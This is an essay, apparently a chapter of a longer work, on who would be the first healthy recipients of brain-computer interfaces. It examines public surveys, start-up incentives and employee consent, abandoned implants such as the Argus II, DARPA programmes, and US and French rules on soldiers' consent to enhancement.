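In Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement*, a survey published in 2022, 57% of Americans thought that widespread use of brain chips for cognitive enhancement would widen the gap between people with higher and lower incomes. Only 10% thought it would narrow the gap, and 30% expected little difference. The question was about widespread use, so most respondents apparently didn't expect the spread of chips to solve the problem. Six in ten thought that most people would feel pressure to get a chip once chips were common.

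The survey predates the first Neuralink implant, so opinion may have changed since. Academics are still concerned about unequal access. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, a 2026 review, found this concern in dozens of publications on embryo screening.

Of Pew's 10,260 respondents, 20% said they would want a brain chip to help them process information and 78% said they would not. Some news coverage made the public sound much keener on implants. Vanian (2022), in *Most people say they’re cool with having chips implanted in their brains*, reported that six in ten would consider an implant they could turn on and off. In fact, 59% said an off switch would make widespread use more acceptable to them.

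Twenty percent of American adults is still more than 50 million people, but Pew's question didn't mention a price. In *Public Attitudes, Interests, and Concerns Regarding Polygenic Embryo Screening*, a 2024 survey of 1,427 Americans, 82% were at least slightly interested in screening their embryos if they were already having IVF. Half of the interested people would pay at most $1,000, and the most anyone would pay was $100,000. The few who would pay fifty or a hundred times as much as the typical respondent may be richer, but they probably also want the screening more.

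## What would companies want from the first users?

If far more people wanted an enhancement than could get one, its maker could choose among them, and might not choose the highest bidders. A thousand sales at the invented price of $300,000 would bring in $300 million, only a little more than Merge Labs, Altman's company, raised before it had a product. Alexander, in *Investors bet on transformative BCI tech for neuro disorders*, puts total investment in BCIs at about $2 billion over two years, from investors hoping for an American market of up to $400 billion. The first users may therefore be worth more to a company as evidence or as a source of data than as customers.

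### A success that investors can see

When Precision Neuroscience (2026) announced a $250 million funding round, it listed its 100-plus patient procedures first among its milestones. Companies also have a lot to lose. Observer reported that Neuralink was valued at $9 billion after a funding round in June 2025, and Infobae reports that some private share sales a year later valued it at up to $42 billion. A death in an early trial of healthy people could destroy much of that value.

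This affects what companies emphasise. Popular Science noted that Neuralink's May 2024 blog post was mostly about Arbaugh's progress, with one paragraph on the threads that had come out of his brain. Arbaugh later told the Wall Street Journal that about 85% of the threads had detached and that his brain had shifted up to three times as much as the company expected, according to Popular Science's *85% of Neuralink implant wires are already detached, says patient*.

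A company would probably want its first healthy users to be physically fit, emotionally stable, reliable about appointments and pleasant on camera. It could be choosy. Current Affairs' *Don’t Let Elon Musk Implant a Device in Your Skull*, a hostile opinion piece, says that Neuralink had 10,000 people on its waiting list when it had implanted 12, though many of them may not have qualified. Choosing this way might keep out some reckless people, but it would also favour people who like the company and are slow to complain.

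But a company hurrying to beat its competitors might take whoever was ready. The same piece quotes a message Musk sent to Neuralink staff after Swiss researchers helped a paralysed man walk: "we are simply not moving fast enough."

A first success with patients attracts more sympathy than one with healthy customers. Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, describes Subsense, which wants people to inhale nanoparticles that a magnetic cap would use to read or stimulate neurons. Subsense is currently experimenting on mice and plans to start with medical uses and eventually offer a consumer product.

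### Hours of brain data

A decoder, the software that turns brain activity into words or commands, learns from examples. Conduit, a start-up, is building one that turns thoughts into text using sensors outside the skull. *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy* (Bashkansky, 2026) explains that Conduit records people's brain activity together with what they were doing at the time, such as the text they wrote, and trains a model to predict text with a similar meaning. Each tenfold increase in hours of data raises the model's score by the same amount. After going from 1,000 hours to 10,000, the company would therefore need another 90,000 hours to get the same improvement again.

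Implants are probably a slow way to collect data on that scale, since Precision collected 180 hours from 70 patients. If fifty employees wore headbands eight hours a day for 250 days, they would produce 100,000 hours of data. The most useful volunteers would be people who sit at a computer all day and write a lot, so companies would prefer programmers to nurses.

Other companies want brain data too. *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech* (Bublitz, Chandler and colleagues, 2025) notes that Synchron sees its implants as a means of "population-level neural data collection" for training AI. BCI SONICS (2026), a Shanghai company working on ultrasound, says it could use data from research and clinical use to improve its models, subject to ethics review and informed consent. Consent is harder to give for brain data than for most data because, as Bublitz and colleagues point out, brain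 signals are mostly outside a person's control and may carry information about processes the person isn't conscious of.

Staff who used the device could also do more work. Bashkansky, who left OpenAI for Conduit in July 2026, imagines putting on a headband at the office in 2027 and looking over graphs that an AI agent has made. The labels confuse her, and within ten seconds the decoder turns her vague confusion into an instruction to fix them and sends it to the agent. She calls this optimistic but highly plausible. But she had just joined the company, and she compares its decoder to GPT-2, a 2019 language model that wrote fluently but often made little sense, so 2027 seems early.

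If the headband worked and made fifty employees 30% more productive, Conduit would get the work of fifteen extra people before it sold anything. A gain of that size probably wouldn't stop a company from selling the product, but a much larger one might, at least for a while, because customers would include competitors. The first users could then be a few hundred employees of one firm, regardless of their wealth. Bashkansky also expects a good number of people to be excited about implants by 2030 because implants would give a better signal. Employees who had worn a headband for three years would be obvious candidates.

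### Merge Labs and OpenAI

Merge Labs would combine these interests with those of an AI developer. Altman co-founded it "in a personal capacity", according to OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026). Two other founders, Alex Blania and Sandro Herbig, hold senior posts at Tools for Humanity, another of Altman's companies, which collects biometric data for the Worldcoin project. The scientists among the founders are Mikhail Shapiro of Caltech and two founders of Forest Neurotech, Tyson Aflalo and Sumner Norman. Forest was a non-profit that used ultrasound to detect brain activity through changes in blood flow. All the founders sit on Merge's board.

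OpenAI joined Merge Labs' $252 million seed round in January 2026 alongside Bain Capital, the video game developer Gabe Newell and others. OpenAI has not disclosed how much it put in, though some news reports credited it with the whole sum. TechInformed's *OpenAI backs Merge Labs in $250m seed round led by Sam Altman* gives a reported valuation of roughly $850 million, at which the round's investors would together own at most about 30%. Merge hasn't said what it will sell. Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026) contrasts it with Bridge Neurotech, a rival that also grew out of Forest and openly wants a mass-market device.

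Under the agreement, OpenAI will work with Merge on AI models for science and other tools, which should speed up the research. Altman is on both sides of the agreement, as head of OpenAI and a member of Merge's board. OpenAI also expects BCIs to become a natural way for anyone to interact with AI, and an AI developer would have several reasons to want a share in that. People currently reach ChatGPT through phones, computers and browsers mostly made by other companies, and they can easily switch to a competitor. A developer that owned the interface could make its own AI the default and learn which answers confused people before they complained. Customers would also be reluctant to leave once a decoder had spent months adapting to their brains.

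The developer would also supply part of the thought. Brain signals are noisy, so OpenAI says these interfaces will need AI that can "interpret intent". Bashkansky compares this to satellite navigation, where software makes a rough position useful by combining it with a map and a route. Here the language model provides the map, and the weaker the signal, the more of the resulting sentence comes from the model. Suppose someone thinks vaguely about a weekend away and the system turns this into a request for a particular hotel. If the hotel is plausible, they may well accept it as what they meant, even if the hotel's owner has paid the developer.

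None of this shows that OpenAI plans to lock users in, and the company has spoken only of collaboration. But the incentive to lock them in already exists and would grow with the number of users.

### Founders and employees

Altman might not be among the first to get an implant. According to UNIAN's *Творець ChatGPT зайнявся розробкою технології об'єднання мозку людини з ШІ*, he has said he wouldn't have anything implanted in his head but would like to think a question and have ChatGPT answer it. A device like the one Merge hopes to build might suit him.

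Founders make good volunteers in some ways. They understand the device, and no boss can pressure them. Phil Kennedy was one such founder when he had his own electrodes implanted in Belize. Medical ethics has sometimes been lenient about self-experimentation. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 forbids experiments that researchers expect to kill or disable someone, "except, perhaps," when the doctors running them are also subjects.

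That exception concerns harm to the volunteer. If the enhancement were large, other people would have more to fear from an experiment that succeeded than from one that failed. A founder who controlled the company could become far more capable than the board members and employees meant to restrain him, and could then decide who was enhanced next.

Employees may feel pressure from their bosses to volunteer. The 2016 edition of the international guideline on good clinical practice, which covers drug trials, counts people as vulnerable if they might volunteer because they hope for a reward or fear that superiors will retaliate if they refuse. Its examples include employees of the pharmaceutical industry. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for research, says that someone independent should ask for consent when a potential participant depends on the doctor running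 the study. American rules require researchers to minimise coercion and undue influence. None of these rules bans employees from taking part.

An ethics board might want an outsider to recruit the volunteers, and might insist that managers never learn who declined. This could work at a drug company with 50,000 staff, but at a start-up everyone can see who is wearing the headband, so managers could tell who declined.

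People can feel pressure without an explicit threat. The South Korean stem-cell researcher Hwang Woo-suk admitted in 2005 that two junior women on his team had donated eggs for his experiments. He said he had turned down their offers. Even if that was true, they worked in a laboratory that needed eggs, for a man who could advance or end their careers.

There is a decent case for letting employees volunteer anyway. They know more about the risks than almost any outsider, and engineers can improve a device faster if they use it themselves, which Neuralink's speech team can't currently do. But many start-up employees hold shares that would be worth little if the product failed. This gives them a reason to play down side effects, so the company would get worse evidence, and the employees' consent would also be doubtful.

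These protections may not apply to a headband. The main American rules cover federally funded research and trials of FDA-regulated products. A private company that asked its staff to try a wellness device might fall outside both, though some states have their own rules. If the device gave people an advantage at work, the pressure to use it would spread beyond the company that made it. Bublitz and colleagues compare this to doping in sport, where athletes accept health risks because their rivals do.

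### When the maker stops supporting the device

Second Sight made the Argus II, a retinal implant that let blind people see patches of light and dark. More than 350 people received one. Fierce Biotech's *'Fantastic technology and a lousy company'* reports that the company began phasing it out in 2019 and then nearly ran out of money. In March 2020 it announced it was laying off 80 of its 108 employees, and it stopped offering upgrades, according to Healthcare Packaging's *Second Sight Leaves Patients with Obsolete Implants*. Its website still advertised "the capacity for future hardware and software upgrades". Users could either keep an implant that nobody would repair or have it surgically removed.

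An implant can fail without warning. Science Friday reports that Barbara Campbell had had hers for four years when it beeped and shut down as she was changing trains in the New York subway. She lost what sight she had. After Second Sight abandoned the Argus II, anyone whose implant failed like this might have lost their artificial vision for good.

NeuroVista, another company that ran out of money, made a device that warned people with epilepsy of coming seizures. In an Australian trial, surgeons implanted it in fifteen patients whom other treatments hadn't helped enough. Electrodes on the surface of the brain sent signals to a unit under the collarbone, software learned each patient's patterns, and a hand-held display showed the warning. Gilbert, Cook and colleagues interviewed six of the patients for *Embodiment and Estrangement* (2017). Four said the device gave them more confidence or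 control. One of the four said "it became me" and that she felt she could do anything with it. Another patient found it was always beeping and always red, and she became depressed.

Rita Leggett, who had had severe epilepsy since she was three, also took part in the trial. According to *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?*, she lived happily with her implant for three years, until NeuroVista ran out of funding in 2013 after spending $70 million. She kept the device as long as she could, but it had to come out because nobody from the company would be there to help if the battery died or the wound became infected. Star-Telegram's *Tiny computer in woman’s brain changed her life* says she was forced to have it removed, while others stress that she consented. Both descriptions seem partly right, since she agreed to the operation but the alternative was keeping an implant that no one could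 maintain.

The ethicist Marcello Ienca and his colleagues argue that removing such an implant might violate a person's human rights. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* suggests that a right to mental integrity could protect an implant that becomes part of someone's mind. Bublitz and colleagues ask whether a manufacturer should keep any property rights in a device once it is part of a person's body, since the law doesn't let anyone own someone else's body parts. Rights like these could stop a solvent company from switching off an implant when a customer missed a payment. They wouldn't have helped Leggett much, because a bankrupt company can't pay engineers to maintain its implants.

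Money set aside in advance might have helped. If supporting one user cost $10,000 a year (another invented figure), supporting a thousand people for twenty years would cost $200 million, most of what Merge raised in its seed round. A start-up probably wouldn't set that much aside unless a regulator required it.

### An honest person with a supplier

A company that stays in business has a different kind of power over its users. Neuralink sent Arbaugh's software fix remotely, and he was lucky that it could. But a company that can improve an implant remotely can probably also slow it down or turn it off.

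An enhanced judge might have to rule on a lawsuit against the maker of her implant. Even if the company hasn't threatened her, she knows it could take away abilities she now thinks of as her own. If she is honest, she will step aside, but only if she notices the influence. If she had truly merged with an AI, an update might make arguments favourable to the company come to mind a little more readily, and they would feel like her own reasoning. An investigator would have to examine the software and find out who could change it, because the fault wouldn't be in her character. The company's founders might not face this pressure themselves, but they could put it on everyone else with an implant.

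This also weakens Musk's hope that many enhanced people would keep each other in check. They could do so only if they were independent, but a thousand people with implants from the same company might all receive the same update overnight. Having several competing makers would help if users could switch between them, but with electrodes in the brain, switching might require another operation.

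## Would soldiers be among the first, and could they refuse?

If an implant gave a large advantage in combat, some soldiers would probably be among the first healthy people to get one. An army can fund implants for decades, while a start-up may run out of money. It also has its own surgeons and thousands of healthy adults who have already agreed to risk their lives. So far, though, the people testing military-funded implants have mostly been civilian patients, and the Pentagon's research for healthy troops has favoured headsets over surgery. American soldiers have a legal right to refuse an experimental implant, but it is much less clear that they could refuse an approved one.

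### Military money and civilian patients

The Pentagon funds much of its BCI research through the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). In 2013 DARPA launched Restoring Active Memory (RAM), a programme to develop an implant that would help injured troops form and recall memories. According to DARPA's *RAM*, doctors have diagnosed more than 270,000 service members with traumatic brain injury since 2000. Neurotech Reports (2015) puts the programme's funding at $40 million.

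The method had already worked in animals. Defense Media Network reports that rodents became 15 to 20% more accurate on a memory task when researchers stimulated the hippocampus, a brain region that helps form memories, with patterns of activity that had accompanied successful remembering. Tests in monkeys also went well.

The first people to try it were patients at Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center in North Carolina. They had epilepsy, and surgeons had already put electrodes in their brains to find where their seizures began. Each patient saw an image on a screen, waited while the screen went blank, and then tried to pick the same image out of several. The researchers recorded the hippocampus during many trials. For each patient, they built a mathematical model that used the firing of cells in one part of the hippocampus to predict how cells in the next part would fire when the memory formed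 properly. In later trials, the electrodes delivered pulses in the predicted pattern while the patient was looking at the image.

With this stimulation, patients scored 37% better than their baseline and did 35% better at recognising photographs they had seen up to 75 minutes earlier. DARPA's *Progress in Quest to Develop a Human Memory Prosthesis* (2018) called the results "remarkable". The percentages are relative, so a 37% gain would raise a score of 50 out of 100 to 68 or 69. Space War's *Progress in Quest to Develop a Human Memory Prosthesis* describes a second RAM project, at the University of Pennsylvania, that stimulated the brain only when software predicted that a patient's memory was about to perform poorly. Its patients recalled 15% more words from lists.

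These are the most promising results so far for improving thinking with an implant, but the Wake Forest study was small, and its patients had epilepsy, which often damages memory. A follow-up with 14 patients, published in 2024, was less encouraging. Stimulation made a significant difference in only about 22% of the combinations of patient and image category, and roughly a third of those differences were for the worse. It helped more often in patients whose memory was already poor, which suggests that a healthy soldier would gain less.

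Civilian patients have also used BCIs to control simulated military aircraft. DARPA revealed in 2015 that Jan Scheuermann, a paralysed woman with an implant for moving a robotic arm, had used it to fly a simulated F-35 fighter. In 2018, it said another volunteer had controlled three simulated aircraft at once.

Another programme, Neural Engineering System Design (NESD), aimed for an implant no bigger than a cubic centimetre that could communicate with up to a million neurons. In 2017 DARPA promised $65 million to six teams. None has come close to reaching a million neurons in a person. Columbia University's team has built a very thin chip with 65,536 electrodes, but it can record from only 1,024 of them at a time and has been tested mostly in animals so far. Another of the six teams, Paradromics, now has a speech implant in its first long-term participant.

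DARPA then turned to healthy troops. DARPA's *Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology* describes N3, a programme to build two-way brain interfaces for "able-bodied service members", who might use them to control drones or defend computer networks. The best existing interfaces needed surgery, which would have put off most potential users. In IEEE Spectrum's *DARPA Wants Brain Interfaces for Able-Bodied Warfighters*, the programme's manager, Al Emondi, says a different approach was needed.

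DARPA's *Six Paths to the Nonsurgical Future of Brain-Machine Interfaces* (2019) announced funding for six teams in its N3 program. They had four years to match the performance of implants. One of the funded researchers called that timetable "aggressive" in IEEE Spectrum's *DARPA Funds Ambitious Brain-Machine Interface Program*, and he was right, since nobody has publicly shown a headset that matches implants. Another funded team, at Rice University, used a magnetic field to make genetically modified fruit flies spread their wings within about half a second.

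### Which soldiers would go first?

Injured soldiers could get implants as patients, like anyone else. *Wounds and Vulnerabilities* identifies six medical uses of BCIs that might help wounded members of special operations forces, and argues that working with them would let scientists influence later military uses. A soldier who returned to duty with an implant might have abilities that uninjured colleagues lacked.

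The most specific forecast for healthy soldiers comes from *Cyborg Soldier 2050* (Emanuel, Walper and colleagues, 2019), a report by a study group that advised the Pentagon. The group expected special forces teams, pilots, drone operators and intelligence staff to be using neural implants by 2030, with wider use by 2050. Early implants would be invasive and perhaps impossible to remove safely, so most troops might refuse them, but elite teams might accept the risk for a big enough advantage. These teams would serve as "probe cohorts", and doctors would monitor them for years during and after their service.

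The date looks much too early, because current implants offer so little to a healthy person. But if a useful implant existed, the units named in the study could easily supply the first group of users. American special operations forces number about 70,000, so if one in a hundred volunteered, there would be 700 people.

But armies have good reasons to wait. Training a fighter pilot costs millions of dollars, and a sensible air force wouldn't risk a pilot's brain to replace a joystick. In *Neurotechnology in the Military Domain*, a primer from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, Mantellassi and Madziwa (2025) describe military work as less advanced than civilian work and mostly confined to laboratories. They think controlling drones is one of the most likely uses. They also report the argument that people have become the slowest part of a system of sensors and machines. An army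 that accepts this argument could connect soldiers' brains to the machines, but it could also leave more decisions to the machines, which requires no surgery.

Fear of rivals might overcome this caution. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Human Augmentation* (2021), written by its planning staff and their German counterparts, calls for more work on enhancing people, but says it isn't official policy. Drone Wars' *MoD report urges embrace of human augmentation to fully exploit drones* (2021), a critical summary, says the report treats humans as the "weakest link" in modern warfare. Britain's Strategic Command (2021) warned that falling behind in this field could be even more dangerous than falling behind in cyber warfare. Small Wars Journal's *Forging the Future Soldier* (2026) still presents enhancement as a way to keep a strategic advantage. RAND's *Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a summary of a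 2020 study for the American military, is more cautious. It lists drone swarms and monitoring soldiers' mental workload as possible uses, but says the safety, legal and ethical problems need attention before anyone deploys the technology.

Little is publicly known about what rivals are doing, so an army might rush to match a programme that doesn't exist. The Cipher Brief lists China and the United States among the biggest spenders on brain research, most of which is civilian. In 2021 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences and eleven of its institutes, alleging that they used biotechnology for military purposes, including "purported brain-control weaponry". The department published no evidence that such weapons worked. Emanuel and colleagues note that many Americans assume their adversaries would be quicker to enhance soldiers, but found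 no rigorous survey of attitudes in other countries.

### What American law says about consent

Section 980 of Title 10 of the United States Code bars the Pentagon from funding an experiment on a human subject unless the subject gives informed consent in advance. A legal representative can consent instead, but only if the research is meant to benefit the subject. The Secretary of Defense can waive the rule for a project to develop a medical product that the armed forces need, if the project may directly benefit the subject. An experiment to make a healthy pilot think faster would be hard to fit into that exception.

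Section 1107 covers drugs that the FDA hasn't approved, or hasn't approved for the intended use. The military must tell soldiers that the drug is unapproved, why they are getting it and what its side effects may be. Soldiers can normally refuse it. Only the President can remove that right, for a particular military operation, after determining in writing that obtaining consent would not be in the interests of national security.

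Section 1107 does not mention devices such as brain implants. Section 1107a does apply to devices, but only those the FDA has authorised for an emergency, such as a chemical or biological attack. A device for controlling drones seems unlikely to qualify. On a plain reading, neither section lets a president impose an experimental brain implant on a soldier.

Approval would remove most of this protection. Commanders already order troops to take approved vaccines, and those who refuse can face punishment or discharge. No court has decided whether a commander could order brain surgery on a healthy soldier. A judge might treat surgery differently, because a vaccine protects the person who gets it and carries much less risk than opening the skull. But a soldier would have to disobey the order or sue to get a ruling.

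A soldier whose rights were violated might also get no compensation. In *Feres v. United States* (1950), the Supreme Court held that service members can't sue the government for negligent injuries that arise from their service. One of the three cases it decided together concerned a soldier named Jefferson, who had an abdominal operation in the army. Eight months later, another surgeon found a 30-inch towel inside him, marked as the property of the Army's medical department. Since 2020, service members have been able to claim compensation for some malpractice in military hospitals, but the Pentagon itself decides these claims.

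The court extended this reasoning to deliberate experiments in *United States v. Stanley* (1987). James Stanley, a master sergeant, volunteered in 1958 to test protective clothing against chemical weapons. Army researchers secretly gave him LSD. He later suffered hallucinations and memory loss, and sometimes woke at night and beat his wife and children without remembering it. He learned the reason in 1975, when the Army wrote asking him to join a follow-up study of its LSD "volunteers". By five votes to four, the Supreme Court ruled that he couldn't sue the responsible officials for violating his constitutional rights, because his injuries were incident to his service. Congress eventually passed a special law for him, and he received about $400,000 in 1996.

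### The Gulf War pills

In 1990, as American troops gathered in Saudi Arabia, the Pentagon feared that Iraq would attack them with nerve gas. Nerve agents permanently disable an enzyme that stops nerves from overstimulating muscles. The drug pyridostigmine bromide, taken before an attack, ties up some of the body's supply of this enzyme for a few hours, so that soman, a particularly fast-acting nerve agent, can't reach that portion. The protected enzyme starts working again as the drug wears off. A soldier who has taken the drug still needs antidotes immediately after an attack.

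The FDA had approved the drug in 1955 for a muscle disease, but not as protection against nerve gas, and researchers couldn't ethically test it by exposing people to soman. The Pentagon argued that asking each soldier for consent wasn't practical in combat, since anyone who refused might endanger the rest of the unit. In December 1990 the FDA issued a rule that let the agency waive consent when getting it wasn't feasible. It then granted waivers for the pills and for a vaccine against botulinum toxin, though commanders in the Gulf decided to make the vaccine voluntary.

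An anonymous serviceman sued in January 1991 and lost. An appeals court upheld the rule that July, after the war had ended, in an opinion by future Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg. By then about 250,000 Americans had taken at least some of the pills. Many never received the side-effect information the FDA had expected the Pentagon to provide, and the Pentagon kept poor records of who had taken what.

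The immediate side effects were mostly mild. Army medical staff who cared for 41,650 of these soldiers reported that about half had noticed effects such as stomach cramps or an urgent need to urinate, and fewer than one in a thousand had to stop taking the pills. The long-term effects are still in dispute. At least a quarter of the roughly 700,000 Americans who served in the war developed lasting problems such as pain, fatigue and poor memory. In 2000 the Institute of Medicine, a scientific advisory body, found the evidence that the pills were a cause inadequate, but in 2008 a federal advisory committee concluded that they were one of the causes. Better records would have made the dispute much easier to settle.

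The pills may have been a reasonable risk. The threat seemed real, and in 2003 the FDA approved the pills for use against soman, based on animal evidence. But the Pentagon had promised to tell the troops about the pills in return for not asking their permission, and it often failed to. Congress passed section 1107 in 1997, and a year later it gave only the President the power to waive consent.

### The anthrax vaccine

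In December 1997 the Pentagon announced that it would vaccinate everyone in the armed forces against anthrax, about 2.4 million people. The vaccine dated from 1970, and the main evidence for it came from a study of mill workers who handled goat hair. Most anthrax in such workers infects the skin, but the Pentagon was worried about spores that an enemy might spread through the air. Hundreds of service members refused the injections, and many of them faced punishment or discharge.

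Six people who were subject to the order sued in 2003. They argued that the FDA had never properly approved the vaccine for inhaled anthrax, so giving it to them without consent broke section 1107. In December Judge Emmet Sullivan agreed and halted compulsory vaccination. He wrote that the government couldn't make troops "serve as guinea pigs for experimental drugs" without their consent or a presidential waiver. Eight days later the FDA declared that the vaccine's licence did cover inhaled anthrax, and Sullivan lifted most of his order. In October 2004 he stopped the programme again, throwing out the FDA's declaration because the agency hadn't given the public a proper chance to comment.

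In 2005 the FDA authorised the anthrax vaccine for emergency use, provided that people could refuse it. Pentagon officials later said that about half of those offered the vaccine refused it once they were no longer ordered to take it. The FDA finished a new review in December 2005 and again approved the vaccine for inhaled anthrax. The Pentagon then made it compulsory for troops in high-risk areas, and later legal challenges failed.

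The plaintiffs won for a while because a judge looked closely at what the FDA had approved the vaccine for. If the FDA approved an implant to help paralysed people use a computer, giving it to a healthy drone pilot would be a different use, and a court might hesitate to let a commander order it. But the soldiers' own wishes mattered little in the vaccine litigation, where they gained and lost the right to refuse as the FDA's paperwork changed.

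### Can a soldier freely volunteer?

An army could avoid these problems by asking only for volunteers, though some critics would say that a soldier's consent is never really free.

Soldiers have to obey orders, so they may hear a superior's suggestion as an order. The Pentagon's research rules forbid superiors from influencing a subordinate's decision about whether to join a study, or being present when researchers recruit volunteers. This is more protection than most employees of a BCI start-up would have. But in a small team, as at a start-up, the protection is weaker because the commander can see who has a device.

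Refusing might also hurt a soldier's career. Emanuel and colleagues wonder whether an enhancement might one day help with promotion, as a training course does now. Civilians face similar pressures, and most people would accept that someone who takes a dangerous job for higher pay has consented. But a civilian can resign, whereas a soldier who leaves before the end of an enlistment can go to prison. An army could reduce the pressure by guaranteeing that anyone who refused would keep their current post, but it couldn't credibly promise them equal chances of promotion if enhanced soldiers did the work better.

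Other members of the unit might also see an unenhanced colleague as a danger to them, and they might be right. Wanting to protect one's friends is a common and often admirable reason to take a risk, so it doesn't make consent invalid. But it becomes a problem when it stops people from asking whether the device works. Emanuel and colleagues observe that special operators tend to seek an advantage, such as dietary supplements, before anyone has shown that it is safe or effective.

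Secrecy is a stronger objection, because nobody can give informed consent to risks they don't know about. Stanley volunteered, but he had agreed only to a test of clothing. An army could disclose an implant's medical risks while keeping its military abilities secret, and it could show the full file to volunteers with a security clearance. But those volunteers couldn't take the file to a doctor of their choice or discuss it with their families, and outside scientists couldn't check it.

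Finally, military doctors are loyal to their patients but also to their commanders, who need enough people fit to fight. So, as in company trials, someone independent should ask for consent. An outside doctor would be better than another officer, but would need a clearance if the project were secret.

These objections show that an army's claim to have willing volunteers deserves little trust if the implant is secret, refusing it harms a soldier's career, and nobody independent has spoken to the volunteers. They don't show that soldiers can never consent. If soldiers never could, armies couldn't run ordinary medical trials, and injured troops would lose treatments that might help them.

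People who enlist agree to risk death, but that doesn't mean they have accepted every smaller risk. They accept the dangers of fighting, which end when they go home, while an implant might stay in the brain for another forty years.

### The French committee's answer

France has considered these questions more openly than most countries. In January 2020 the defence ministry asked its new ethics committee about enhanced soldiers, and the committee's *Opinion on the Augmented Soldier* (Defence Ethics Committee, 2020) came out that December. The opinion looks about ten years ahead and covers drugs, implants and other interventions that cross what it calls the "body barrier". IRSEM (2021), a French military research institute, called it a fundamental step in understanding the subject.

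The committee wants research to be very open, so that France doesn't fall behind, but it would limit which enhancements can be used. It would prohibit genetic modification, any enhancement whose effects haven't been studied first, and any that would prevent a soldier from returning to civilian life. Commanders should seek reversible enhancements wherever possible. Soldiers should always learn the risks in advance and receive medical follow-up for years afterwards. The committee explicitly rejects the idea that a soldier's willingness to die could excuse an untested enhancement.

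Consent is the normal rule, but commanders may override it in situations they have formally defined. The committee points out that France already overrides consent for vaccines and malaria drugs. Drugs that keep people awake, by contrast, require consent. During France's 2011 operation in Libya, 37% of air force pilots didn't take slow-release caffeine, even though they flew at night. The committee accepts that soldiers can refuse caffeine because many can do the job without it.

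This reasoning is worrying when applied to implants, because if soldiers may refuse an enhancement on the grounds that it makes little difference, their right to refuse weakens as the enhancement becomes more powerful. They might be compelled to accept an implant that greatly improved their unit's chances of survival, even though they could refuse one that only moved a cursor faster. American law depends more on whether regulators have approved the product. But a powerful implant is also more likely to win approval, so under both systems soldiers might have the least protection against the most powerful implants.

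To counter peer pressure, the committee recommends generally giving the same enhancement to soldiers in the same unit who have the same qualifications and duties, unless there is a medical reason not to. This would stop enhanced soldiers from looking down on the others, but it has a similar drawback, because anyone who objected would have little choice except to leave the unit.

The opinion covers only what crosses the body barrier, so it excludes virtual reality headsets and other external equipment. It would probably also exclude a wearable interface like the one DARPA wanted from N3, even if the device could write to the brain. This gap matters because an army could give headsets to far more people than it could operate on.

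In *Soldat « augmenté », humain minoré* (2021), the philosophers Bernadette Bensaude-Vincent and Emmanuel Hirsch and the medical professor Kostas Kostarelos argued that altering a combatant's human characteristics can't be justified. That seems too sweeping, since vaccines and caffeine alter soldiers too, but the objection is easier to defend when applied to a permanent change in how someone thinks.

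### What happens when a soldier leaves?

Rita Leggett lost her epilepsy implant because its maker ran out of money. An army is much less likely to run out. Supporting a thousand users for twenty years would cost the $200 million estimated earlier, which is a trivial sum for the Pentagon.

Deciding what to do with the implant is harder. The army might want it back, especially if the technology were secret or could record what its owner saw and heard. But Emanuel and colleagues say researchers don't yet know whether implanting electrodes is reversible, or how far the brain's networks adapt to them. Removing the implant might not return a former soldier to who they were when they enlisted, and they could lose abilities they had come to rely on over a decade of work. The French committee gives the deliberately extreme example of a soldier whose artificial arm is also a weapon and can't be removed,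 which its rule would forbid from the start. A brain implant that nobody can safely remove might break the same rule, though less obviously if its owner could still live a normal life.

If the army left the implant in place and working, the army would have to maintain it. Emanuel and colleagues ask whether the Pentagon should then require much longer service from enhanced soldiers in return for the cost. A volunteer might agree to this at 25 and regret it at 35. An army could also use maintenance to control people, since someone who depends on an implant will hesitate to criticise the institution that repairs it.

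Leaving implants in would also spread enhancement beyond the army. If the army kept 700 enhanced people in service and a tenth of them left each year, there would be 700 enhanced veterans after ten years. Some would work for police forces or security companies, and others might go into politics. Whatever made them safe in uniform would have to keep working once they no longer had a commander. The army could turn off the enhancement and leave the hardware in, but the veteran would then bear the risks of an implant without any of the benefits.

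### Would obedience make them safer?

An enhanced soldier may seem safer than an enhanced billionaire. Soldiers have superiors who can punish them, doctors who examine them regularly and, in some jobs, security checks like those for people who handle nuclear weapons. They are used to having power they may use only under orders. An army would notice fairly quickly if a soldier started acting alone, and the implant might record the evidence.

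All this makes the soldier answerable to the army, but it protects everyone else only if the people giving the orders are trustworthy and are themselves accountable. Seven hundred obedient soldiers could give one commander more power than the same number of quarrelsome civilians with the same implants would, enough even to take over a government.

The technology could strengthen that control. Mantellassi and Madziwa describe a possible future in which commanders send orders directly to a soldier's brain or use an implant to regulate emotions and decisions, though they call this one of the more speculative uses. INSS's *Moving at WARP Speed Toward Developing the Cyborg Soldier*, an essay from the US National Defense University, discusses a less dramatic system that seems more plausible. It would monitor soldiers' bodies and automatically give them drugs to improve their physical and mental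 performance. If such a system could calm a soldier's fear, it could presumably also ease their guilt.

The French committee anticipated part of this problem. It would ban any cognitive enhancement that affected a soldier's free will in deciding to fire. It also warns against substances that remove fear, compassion or doubt, because a soldier without those feelings might fail to recognise an unlawful order. But it would also ban enhancements that led soldiers to overstep their disciplinary obligations. An implant that made someone slightly more willing to follow orders could easily comply with that last rule, and the rule on free will might not apply if the orders were to spy on people or arrest them.

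A soldier who can refuse an unlawful order is sometimes the last protection other people have. In March 1968, during the massacre of Vietnamese villagers at My Lai, the US helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between a group of civilians and the American soldiers advancing on them. He told his crew to fire on the Americans if they attacked. An implant that kept him calm and focused on his assigned mission might have made him a more reliable soldier, but the people he rescued would probably have died.

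## Do ambitious and risk-tolerant people put themselves forward?

Wealth, employers and armies would limit who could merge with AI first, but people would still have to agree to an operation they don't need, and the few who agreed would be unusual. The evidence suggests they would accept risk more readily than most people. Whether they would also want power over others, or cheat to get it, seems to depend a lot on what they would gain by going first.

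### The argument from transgression

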